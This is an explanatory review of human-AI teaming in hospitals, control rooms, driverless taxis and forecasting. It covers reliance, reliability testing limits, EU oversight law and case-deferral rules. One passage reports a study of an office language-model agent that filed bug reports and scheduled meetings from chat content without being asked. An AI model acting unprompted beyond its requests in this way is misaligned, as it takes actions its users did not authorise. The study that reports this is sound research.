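# Human-AI teams in high-stakes systems: the limits of full automation and how to evaluate and validate teams

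## What a human-AI team is

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose joint work produces a decision. Such teams work in hospitals, control rooms, cockpits and bank fraud departments, where a wrong decision can kill someone or lose a lot of money. Organisations in these settings use AI for only part of the job.

Hospital wards are a well-studied example. Nurses watch for patients who are about to get much worse, and many hospitals run software that uses the electronic record to compute an early-warning score, a running estimate of that risk. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested one such system, CONCERN, in four hospitals in the northeastern United States in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Most scores rely on vital signs and laboratory results, but CONCERN relies on the charting habits of nurses,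 who measure more and write more when a patient worries them, often before the vital signs change. Casey (2025) explains in *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* that the mere fact that someone took a white blood count at two in the morning is a warning sign.

Every hour the software estimates each patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. It doesn't sound an alarm or order treatment. A nurse who sees yellow can open the details, go to the bedside, call a doctor or carry on as before. Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not, and the hospitals left their rules for escalating care unchanged. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower where staff saw the icon,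 and the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher, which fits with staff acting sooner. The absolute difference in deaths was small because few patients died in either group. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% died where staff saw the icon and 0.95% where they didn't.

Deciding whether to escalate a patient's care is high-stakes, meaning that errors can cause death, injury or large losses and are hard to reverse. Full automation would mean that the AI decides and acts on every case, with no person able to change the outcome in time. CONCERN is far from fully automated, and without nurses it would lose its data. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without the nurses' decisions and opinions.

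A teaming algorithm connects the predictive model to the nurse. It decides who handles a case, or when and how AI advice reaches the person. In CONCERN, it consists of a few rules. The icon appears after a patient's first 24 hours in hospital, changes colour at set cut-offs, and is shown to the whole care team without interrupting anyone. At Yale New Haven Hospital, by contrast, alerts go to the mobile phones of a dedicated team of critical-care nurses, who read the record and examine the patient if necessary, according to *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses*. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) studies a Romanian hospital that sends ranked alerts to the ward's nursing station, where only designated nurses may document the response.

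A score's accuracy does not measure these choices. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores across 362,926 patient encounters. The best was a machine-learning model with an AUROC of 0.895. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not.) The National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, reached 0.831. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Because a nurse may miss a correct alert or act on a false one, the researchers want hospitals to evaluate the algorithm and its users together.

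### Tools, remote supervisors and signatures

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report with a mainly military focus, requires two things of an AI teammate: interdependence, meaning that each member's work depends on the other's, and some autonomy in carrying out its part. In the report's example, a soldier may depend on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of them is a member of the squad. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, add duration, since people usually form a team on purpose and keep it going for more than one interaction. CONCERN is a borderline case. It runs without a prompt, and the dependence goes both ways, because its score depends on charting and can change what the staff do next. However, it cannot discuss a patient or take on a new role.

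Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experimental studies of human-AI teaming. In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI made a recommendation and one person made the final decision, which many engineers would call decision support. Related terms also overlap. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares ten such concepts, including human-machine collaboration, human-machine symbiosis and human-autonomy teaming.

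In remote supervision, a person oversees machines from a distance, often several at once, as when an operator in a control centre watches a fleet of driverless vehicles. Whether the operator and a vehicle form a team depends on the decision. If the vehicle stops at a blocked road and waits for the operator to choose a route, they make that decision jointly. But if it must brake within a second, the operator can only watch, and the braking is fully automated. A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies committee, listed what a person needs for meaningful control: freedom of choice, a way to affect the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

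A formal sign-off can exist without any of these. The Romanian hospital's procedure requires nurses to document that they verified the AI's output before acting on it, and it adds four other duties, such as recording the software version. Tănase and colleagues audited ten interactions for each of 87 nurses, and only 44 nurses met all five criteria every time. The standard is strict, but it mostly measures paperwork, since a nurse can record a check that never happened or examine a patient carefully and forget to note it. The European Union's AI Act goes further by calling for overseers with competence, authority and support, but those duties do not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

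Researchers also disagree about whether software can be a "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the word misleads users about what the software can do. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which make it clear that people stay in control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) connects this view to a worry about blame, because calling software a teammate makes it less clear who is responsible. According to Stefik's *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2024), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots could not behave as people expect teammates to in unpredictable, high-stakes situations, and that designers should therefore treat them as tools.

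The National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of good teammates, but it kept the word "teammate" as a description of functions. It noted that armed forces already work with dogs and other animals, and that nobody considers a search dog its handler's equal in authority or responsibility. Since the committee also wants a human in charge, the two camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests. They disagree about whether the word "teammate" leads users to expect abilities that the software lacks, which experiments could settle. In the meantime, anyone can measure how well a person and an AI perform together without deciding what to call the AI.

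### Four common arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. CONCERN works this way, and so do most laboratory experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

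In other teams, the AI decides most cases itself and defers the rest, passing them to a person. A bank's software might approve or block most card payments within milliseconds and send the doubtful ones to an analyst. The teaming algorithm is the rule that selects the doubtful cases. Researchers have formulas for setting this rule, which weigh the AI's likely errors against the analyst's. The analyst never sees the payments that the software misjudged with confidence.

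In some teams the AI acts and the person monitors it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Engineers call the person's role supervisory control. The person sets the goals, watches whether the system behaves normally, and steps in when it does not, which on most days leaves little to do.

Finally, the members can do different sub-tasks. Hughes and Habli describe a simulated reconnaissance flight with an AI as navigator, one person as pilot and another as photographer. The mission needs all three, and no member's job is to approve another's output. Despite this arrangement's appeal, only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance.

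A single workplace can mix these arrangements. The same bank might have its software decide small payments, defer large ones to the analyst, and give advice on those.

### Augmentation, synergy and reliance

Judging a team requires comparing its score (T) with the scores that the human alone (H) and the AI alone (A) would get on the same cases. Augmentation means that T is greater than H. Synergy means that T is greater than both H and A. Some researchers call synergy "complementarity". *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does so, and uses "impairment" for cases in which AI assistance makes human decisions worse. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) uses "augmentation" differently, for a way of working with AI, whether or not it improves the result.

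An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows how much the two measures can differ. In one task, participants classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and in another they classified images of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | Human alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Team (T) | T minus H | T minus the better of H and A |
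|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI improved on people's unaided performance more with the hotel reviews than with the birds. But on the reviews, the AI alone was more accurate than the team. A study that left out the AI-alone score would miss this and report the hotel task as the bigger success. The CONCERN trial has no AI-alone score, and could hardly have one, because an icon cannot treat a patient. Its result is evidence of augmentation, but it does not show whether there was synergy.

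Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, is one cause of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. A high rate of agreement with the AI is therefore weak evidence of appropriate reliance by itself.

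The team scores in the table depend on when people relied on the AI. A team's score equals the AI's score, plus the share of cases in which the AI was wrong and the person's final answer was right, minus the share in which the AI was right and the final answer was wrong. People corrected more errors than they introduced with the bird images, so the team scored 17 points higher than the AI alone, but they introduced more than they corrected with the hotel reviews, where the team scored 4 points lower.

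### From function allocation to language-model agents

The field began with the question of how to divide work between people and machines. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people did better, such as noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines did better, such as fast calculation and tireless repetition. Engineers could then assign each function to whichever was better at it, a practice known as function allocation. Such a list goes out of date as machines improve, and it gives little guidance on how people and machines should coordinate.

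J.C.R. Licklider, who later ran the US defence research office that funded much early computer science, was interested in coordination. In 1957 he tracked his own working time, and in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time had gone on getting ready to think, such as looking things up, plotting graphs and putting data into comparable form. He proposed that people should set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. Stefik notes that Licklider expected such partnerships to outperform people or computers alone, which would be synergy.

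Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, while working on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything and ignoring the person. At level four the computer suggests one action. At level five it carries out that action if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. Full automation therefore starts around level six, depending on whether the person has enough time to use the veto.

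A single number proved too coarse to describe a system, so in 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. CONCERN would rate high on analysis and at the bottom on action. The National Academies committee later complained that readers had taken the levels to mean that more AI control must leave less human control.

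In its 2022 report, the committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in time. The committee also found that no existing model could quantify how much each factor matters.

Since then, agents built on language models have started to fill the AI's role in the team. These programs can plan a task and carry out its steps with other software. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied one that a large technology company gave to more than 20 of its teams over five months. The agent had its own account, a memory for each team and access to chats, documents and code. Unlike an early-warning score, which has one fixed job, it served several people at once and moved between tasks. It could also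 file a bug report or schedule a meeting because of something it had picked up in a group chat, without being asked.

Users reported in interviews (17 were interviewed) that the agent often failed to grasp their team's unwritten rules, and felt that it should earn its autonomy step by step. Some of the people who built the agent also co-wrote the study, though separate researchers ran and analysed the interviews. The agent was used for office work, where a misplaced meeting does little harm, so the study is better evidence of how people react to such agents than of how safe the agents would be on a hospital ward.

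More capable AI has not removed the gap between augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and found that human-AI teams on average did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Their earlier work, on mostly older systems, found the same pattern.

Agents change what a tester has to examine. An engineer can look up the cut-off that turns CONCERN's icon yellow and work out what changing it would do. Qadri and colleagues' agent had some fixed limits, such as a list of people it could message privately, but within those limits the language model's interpretation of a conversation determined when the agent spoke. Part of the teaming algorithm is therefore inside the model, with no single threshold to inspect, so a tester has to infer the rule from the agent's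 behavior.

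## Why full automation may be out of reach, and where it is not

Many arguments for human-AI teams start from the premise that high-stakes work cannot be fully automated. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue this for critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. They want people to set firm limits on what AI may do there, because fully autonomous AI "remains inadequate under conditions of systemic surprise".

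Calling full automation "unachievable" can mean three things: the AI can't do the task, it can but nobody can show in advance that it will do so safely enough, or law or ethics requires a person however good the AI is. Each claim needs its own evidence. A better model may be able to do a task that earlier models couldn't, yet be no easier to prove safe. Evidence about capability or safety also doesn't settle what a legislature should allow.

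### Can the AI do the task?

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, worked with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control to describe the decisions made in their control rooms. When a power line carries too much current, it heats up and expands, and eventually disconnects automatically. An engineer can prevent this by rerouting power, changing power stations' output, limiting consumption or using batteries, but must act before a deadline that can be calculated. The best choice depends on forecasts, on which equipment is under repair, and on outside events such as a storm, a protest or the Olympics. The engineer usually works it out by trying options in a simulator and drawing on experience.

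Rare and novel cases are one reason to doubt that an AI could take over this job. A model learns from past cases, so common situations shape it most. A one-in-a-million event may be missing from its training data, and a new combination of faults will be. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish ordinary variation, which a model can represent statistically, from crises that break the model's assumptions. In a crisis, they write, an automated system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The damage can also spread. For example, a power failure can take down communications and then whatever depends on them.

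Even a familiar situation can cause trouble for automation if it is uncommon. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a fault in Waymo's driverless taxis. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by the cars around its buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by mid-November 2025, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. In November 2026 the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents had happened after the update. The engineers knew which situation they had to fix, but apparently still did not fix it. Human drivers also pass stopped school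 buses, and we can't tell whether they do so more often than Waymo's cars without a rate for each.

Conditions also change. A grid model can lose accuracy as equipment ages, demand rises and wind and solar power replace steadier sources. Engineers try to contain this problem by specifying the conditions a system is designed for, called its operational design domain. A driverless car's domain might exclude snow and motorways. But in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) call the validation of these domains an open research question and warn that a system may have trouble detecting that it has reached the edge of its domain.

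Finally, people on site may know things that the AI does not. Railway companies are exploring an arrangement in which an AI proposes a new timetable after a disruption and a dispatcher checks it against information that nobody has put into the system. A nurse at the bedside may also know things that the system does not contain. This is the most durable of the three difficulties, because even a much better model cannot use a fact it never receives. But it is not permanent, because a hospital can add sensors and a language-model agent can message the ward for information.

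Many older claims about what AI cannot do are now out of date. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Waymo's cars now make such turns routinely. According to the company's safety data up to June 2026, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers over the same distance. Levy and Murnane were thinking of hand-written rules, and engineers got around the problem by letting software learn from examples. Claims that AI cannot do a task should therefore include the system tested and the date.

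Sharma and Pursiainen reply that surprise is a permanent feature of complex infrastructure, which more advanced AI will not remove. That is plausible, but surprise affects people too. Sharma and Pursiainen concede that in a crisis human attention narrows, misjudgements increase, and stress and overload make decisions worse, and they conclude that neither people nor AI are sufficient alone. But they cite no experiment that compares how people and AI perform on the same unfamiliar case, which is the comparison that matters for automation. Their argument supports planning for failure more than it supports the view that a person must make the decision.

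### Can anyone show in advance that it is safe?

An AI might do a task extremely well without anyone being able to prove it. Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would produce it at most 5% of the time:

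(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Statisticians call it the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the tester needs about 4.7/*p* cases instead.

The same formula works for hours of operation. Aircraft designers aim for less than one failure per billion flight hours in systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 342,000 years of continuous operation for one copy of the system, or 342 years for a thousand copies.

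The burden is even heavier in practice because the formula assumes that the test cases have the same mix as real ones, that somebody notices every failure, and that the software doesn't change during testing. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission should be one in a billion. A tester running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

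Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, programmers had removed six bugs from a program, and its failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

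Their result has an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested quickly, which matters for AI. The required test time grows with the number of decisions a system makes per hour, and a flight computer may make ten per second. If a system decides only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in about 16 months. A hospital's early-warning score is closer to this case, since developers can run it quickly on old records. They would still have to establish the right answer for every record, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the test. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

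Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before the public used them.

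How much this matters depends on the target the system has to beat. The table applies the rule of three to each of four targets. The first two are the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison in the cities where it operates.

| Target | Rate | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate of injury crashes | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million miles |
| Human rate of crashes with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
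| US traffic deaths, as used by Kalra and Paddock | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A company could do the testing for the top row with a small fleet and safety drivers on board, but not for the bottom row. The claim that nobody can prove an AI safe is therefore strong for rare catastrophes, such as a plane crash or a national blackout, and weak for errors that people make often.

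The formula also gives no reason to prefer teams, because it is the same whoever or whatever makes the decision. To show that nurses and software together miss fewer than one emergency in 100,000, a hospital needs 300,000 cases without a miss, the same number it would need for the software alone. The team is harder to test, because software can process old records overnight while nurses have to work through cases at human speed. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) supports testing teams with real participants, but would reserve it for systems close to deployment because it is slow and expensive.

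Having a person check the AI does not by itself establish that the team is reliable enough. Suppose the AI errs once in 10,000 cases and the person misses one error in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one team failure in ten million cases, but Butler and Finelli rejected the same step for voting programs. The multiplication is valid only if the person misses one in 1,000 on the cases that the AI gets wrong. Those cases may be hard for people too, and a person who has seen the AI's answer is no longer an independent check. Evaluators therefore have to measure how often people catch the AI's errors, and the rate is often disappointingly low.

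A long record of safe human work is a better reason to keep people involved, because it lets an organisation introduce AI gradually and compare results at each step. This supports using a human-AI team during the transition, but it does not settle whether the team should be permanent.

### Does the law or ethics require a person?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and to stop the system. How far these measures go depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

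Article 14 requires human approval of individual results in only one area, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. For everything else, the Act requires that people be able to oversee the system but, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, does not prohibit fully automated operation.

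Suppose software balances the load on a power grid within milliseconds. An overseer can switch it off, but nobody can reverse a decision before the grid responds. By the definition used so far, each decision is fully automated, even though a person controls whether the software keeps running. The Act's wording on proportionate measures seems to allow this, though no court has yet ruled on it.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists critical infrastructure, employment,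 law enforcement and border management among the uses with the earlier date. The delay was partly meant to let companies see the technical standards first.

The Act also does not cover some high-stakes decisions. Its high-risk list includes credit scoring but exempts software that detects financial fraud, so a bank can let software block payments without having to meet Article 14. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval law. In the United States, several states already allow taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The law does not always require a person, so anyone planning a system has to check the rule for its particular use and place.

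The main ethical argument against full automation concerns accountability. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for everything it does, and the machine itself cannot take the blame. Proponents conclude that if somebody must answer for a death, a person should make the decision. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise write that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners.

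Critics reply that adding a person can make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision, despite having little control over the machine. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Federal investigators faulted both the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and the company's weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable.

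A company can also answer for its machines directly. When Waymo's cars passed school buses, there was no driver to fine, but the regulator could still question the company, which voluntarily recalled its software. Insurers can similarly charge a fleet's owner for injuries. Under these arrangements, someone must explain the failure, pay for it and fix it, which is much of what people want from accountability.

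More accurate software helps less with decisions that depend on values. If a grid operator has to cut power to one district to save the rest, it can't settle whether to cut off the district with the hospital or the one with the water plant. Sharma and Pursiainen propose that people set such priorities and limits and that the AI act within them. That is a good reason for people to write the policy, but not for requiring a person to approve each switch, especially if waiting for approval would black out both districts. When requiring a human decision on ethical grounds makes the outcome worse, supporters of the rule should count the resulting deaths as well as the gain in accountability.

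### Driverless taxis

People are too slow for some tasks. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) describes a category of work in which human participation would make the result worse, such as high-speed trading and defence against fast cyberattacks. Automatic relays have disconnected faulty power lines for decades without AI or human approval.

Driving is a more serious test, because people have done it for more than a century. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. Its own crash count includes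 crashes that other drivers caused.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers is difficult because companies had to report even small scrapes to NHTSA until June 2025, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The two analyses handle this reporting gap differently.

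| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes compared | Those with an injury or an inflated airbag | Those that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human drivers | Police data from the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Police data from the whole urban area |
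| Unreported human crashes | Assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported | No correction, but leaves out minor Waymo crashes |
| Main result | 82% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |

Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies. They judged 159 serious enough that an ordinary driver might have called the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. Because the judgments were subjective, two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and they counted doubtful cases against the cars.

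Waymo's estimate does not depend heavily on its assumption about unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human injury rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the company's method earlier, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

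The results differ more between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed 4% more often than people. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and the choice of comparison drivers probably matters too. Waymo drove mostly in the dense city, while Teoh and colleagues compared it with drivers across a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Dense streets generally have more crashes, so this comparison may understate the reduction in San Francisco.

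Both analyses have other weaknesses. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the cars may still be worse than a careful, sober driver. Neither analysis covers motorways. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That cannot explain the whole difference, because airbags inflate in empty cars too, and crashes that inflated an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent in Waymo's data. Both analyses also rely on Waymo's published mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates can cover only companies that release these figures, and most do not. The record therefore provides evidence about Waymo's cars, but little about those of its competitors.

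Deaths remain the hardest outcome to assess, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation would suggest. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles. The human rate in their data implies about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's fleet has since driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo says that it still has too few miles to test deaths separately. Its record does show that its cars prevent injuries, but the company collected most of this evidence after it had opened its service to the public, so nobody could have shown this the same way beforehand.

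On ordinary city streets, a Waymo car's AI makes the decisions that most directly cause or prevent a crash, and it makes them better than the average driver. Nobody has shown that putting a person behind the wheel would improve on this. As with other remotely supervised vehicles, steering and braking are fully automated but some decisions are joint, because the car can request information from a remote worker in confusing situations. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the cars share the road with human drivers, while people monitor the fleet and regulators set the rules.

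### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a different kind of counter-case, because the AI does better than the official forecast but people still have the final say. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare predictions from several computer models, which have included AI models since June 2025, and publish an official forecast of a storm's path and strength. One of the AI models, from Google DeepMind, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026).

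In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's model with the official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well. The comparison ends before the usual peak of the season, so a few storms could greatly affect the result. Still, the official forecasters can see the model's prediction before publishing their own, so this is a case where a human-AI team predicted storm paths less accurately than the AI alone.

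Lowry's comparison does not show that the model should issue the warnings. Besides the storm's path, a warning depends on the storm surge, how long a county needs to clear its roads, and how a needless evacuation would affect public trust, and the comparison tested none of these other factors. It does give reason to question one step, in which forecasters move the predicted path away from the best model's. The center already publishes yearly accuracy figures for its own forecasts and the models it uses. Over several seasons, it could count how often the forecasters' changes brought the predicted path closer to the storm's actual path, and stop making the kinds of change that usually don't help.

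## Dividing cases and tasks between people and AI

A teaming algorithm has to predict, before anyone decides a case, whether a person or the AI will do better on it. Engineers have worked on this problem since at least 1957, when C. K. Chow studied which printed characters a reading machine should decline to identify. The mathematics is now well developed, but there is less evidence about how well these methods work with real people, because most researchers test them with simulated ones.

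### Confidence thresholds

The simplest teaming algorithm divides cases by the AI's confidence. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. It usually gives each category a probability, and the highest probability is its confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold chosen by the designer, the AI decides the case. Otherwise, a person does.

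*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* applies this rule to an eye disease that doctors treat with injections. The software scores how active the disease is. The researchers examined what would happen if a person took over whenever the score implied a 20% to 80% chance that the patient needed an injection. The software would decide 323 of 412 examinations, with 92.3% accuracy, and would defer the other 89. Those 89 included 36 of the software's 61 errors, so the rule would give people the cases where the software was wrong more often.

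Deferring those cases helps only if doctors get more of them right than the software, which got 53 of the 89. The threshold doesn't account for how well doctors do on these cases, and a scan that is ambiguous to the software may be just as ambiguous to a doctor. The rule also works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the AI is right on about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. If it is often wrong when it reports 99% confidence, those errors never reach a person because the cases aren't deferred.

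### A worked example: 1,000 alerts

Suppose a bank has 1,000 fraud alerts to resolve, of which 700 are routine and 300 are unusual. The AI gets 95% of the routine alerts and 60% of the unusual ones right, while people get 90% and 80% right. The AI alone would get 665 + 180 = 845 right, and people alone would get 630 + 240 = 870. If the AI handles the routine alerts and people handle the unusual ones, the team gets 665 + 240 = 905 right, which is synergy because it is more than either would get alone.

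A confidence threshold produces this result if the AI's confidence is high on routine alerts and low on unusual ones. But suppose people were right on only 50% of the unusual alerts. The AI's confidence would be the same, so people would still review the same 300 alerts, and the team would get 665 + 150 = 815 right, 30 fewer than the AI alone.

Staff time is also limited. Moving an unusual alert from the AI to a person adds 0.2 correct decisions on average. If people can review only 150 alerts, they can add at most 30 correct decisions, for a total of 875.

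Routing errors reduce these totals. Sending a routine alert to a person loses 0.05 correct decisions on average, and leaving an unusual one with the AI loses 0.2. If the routing rule misplaces a share *e* of each type, the team makes 905 − 95*e* correct decisions. The team still makes 895.5 when *e* is 10%, but it does no better than people alone when *e* is about 37%.

| Arrangement | Expected correct decisions |
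|---|---|
| AI alone | 845 |
| People alone | 870 |
| People take all 300 unusual alerts | 905 |
| The same, with 10% of each type misplaced | 895.5 |
| People take 150 unusual alerts | 875 |
| People take 150 alerts chosen at random | 848.75 |

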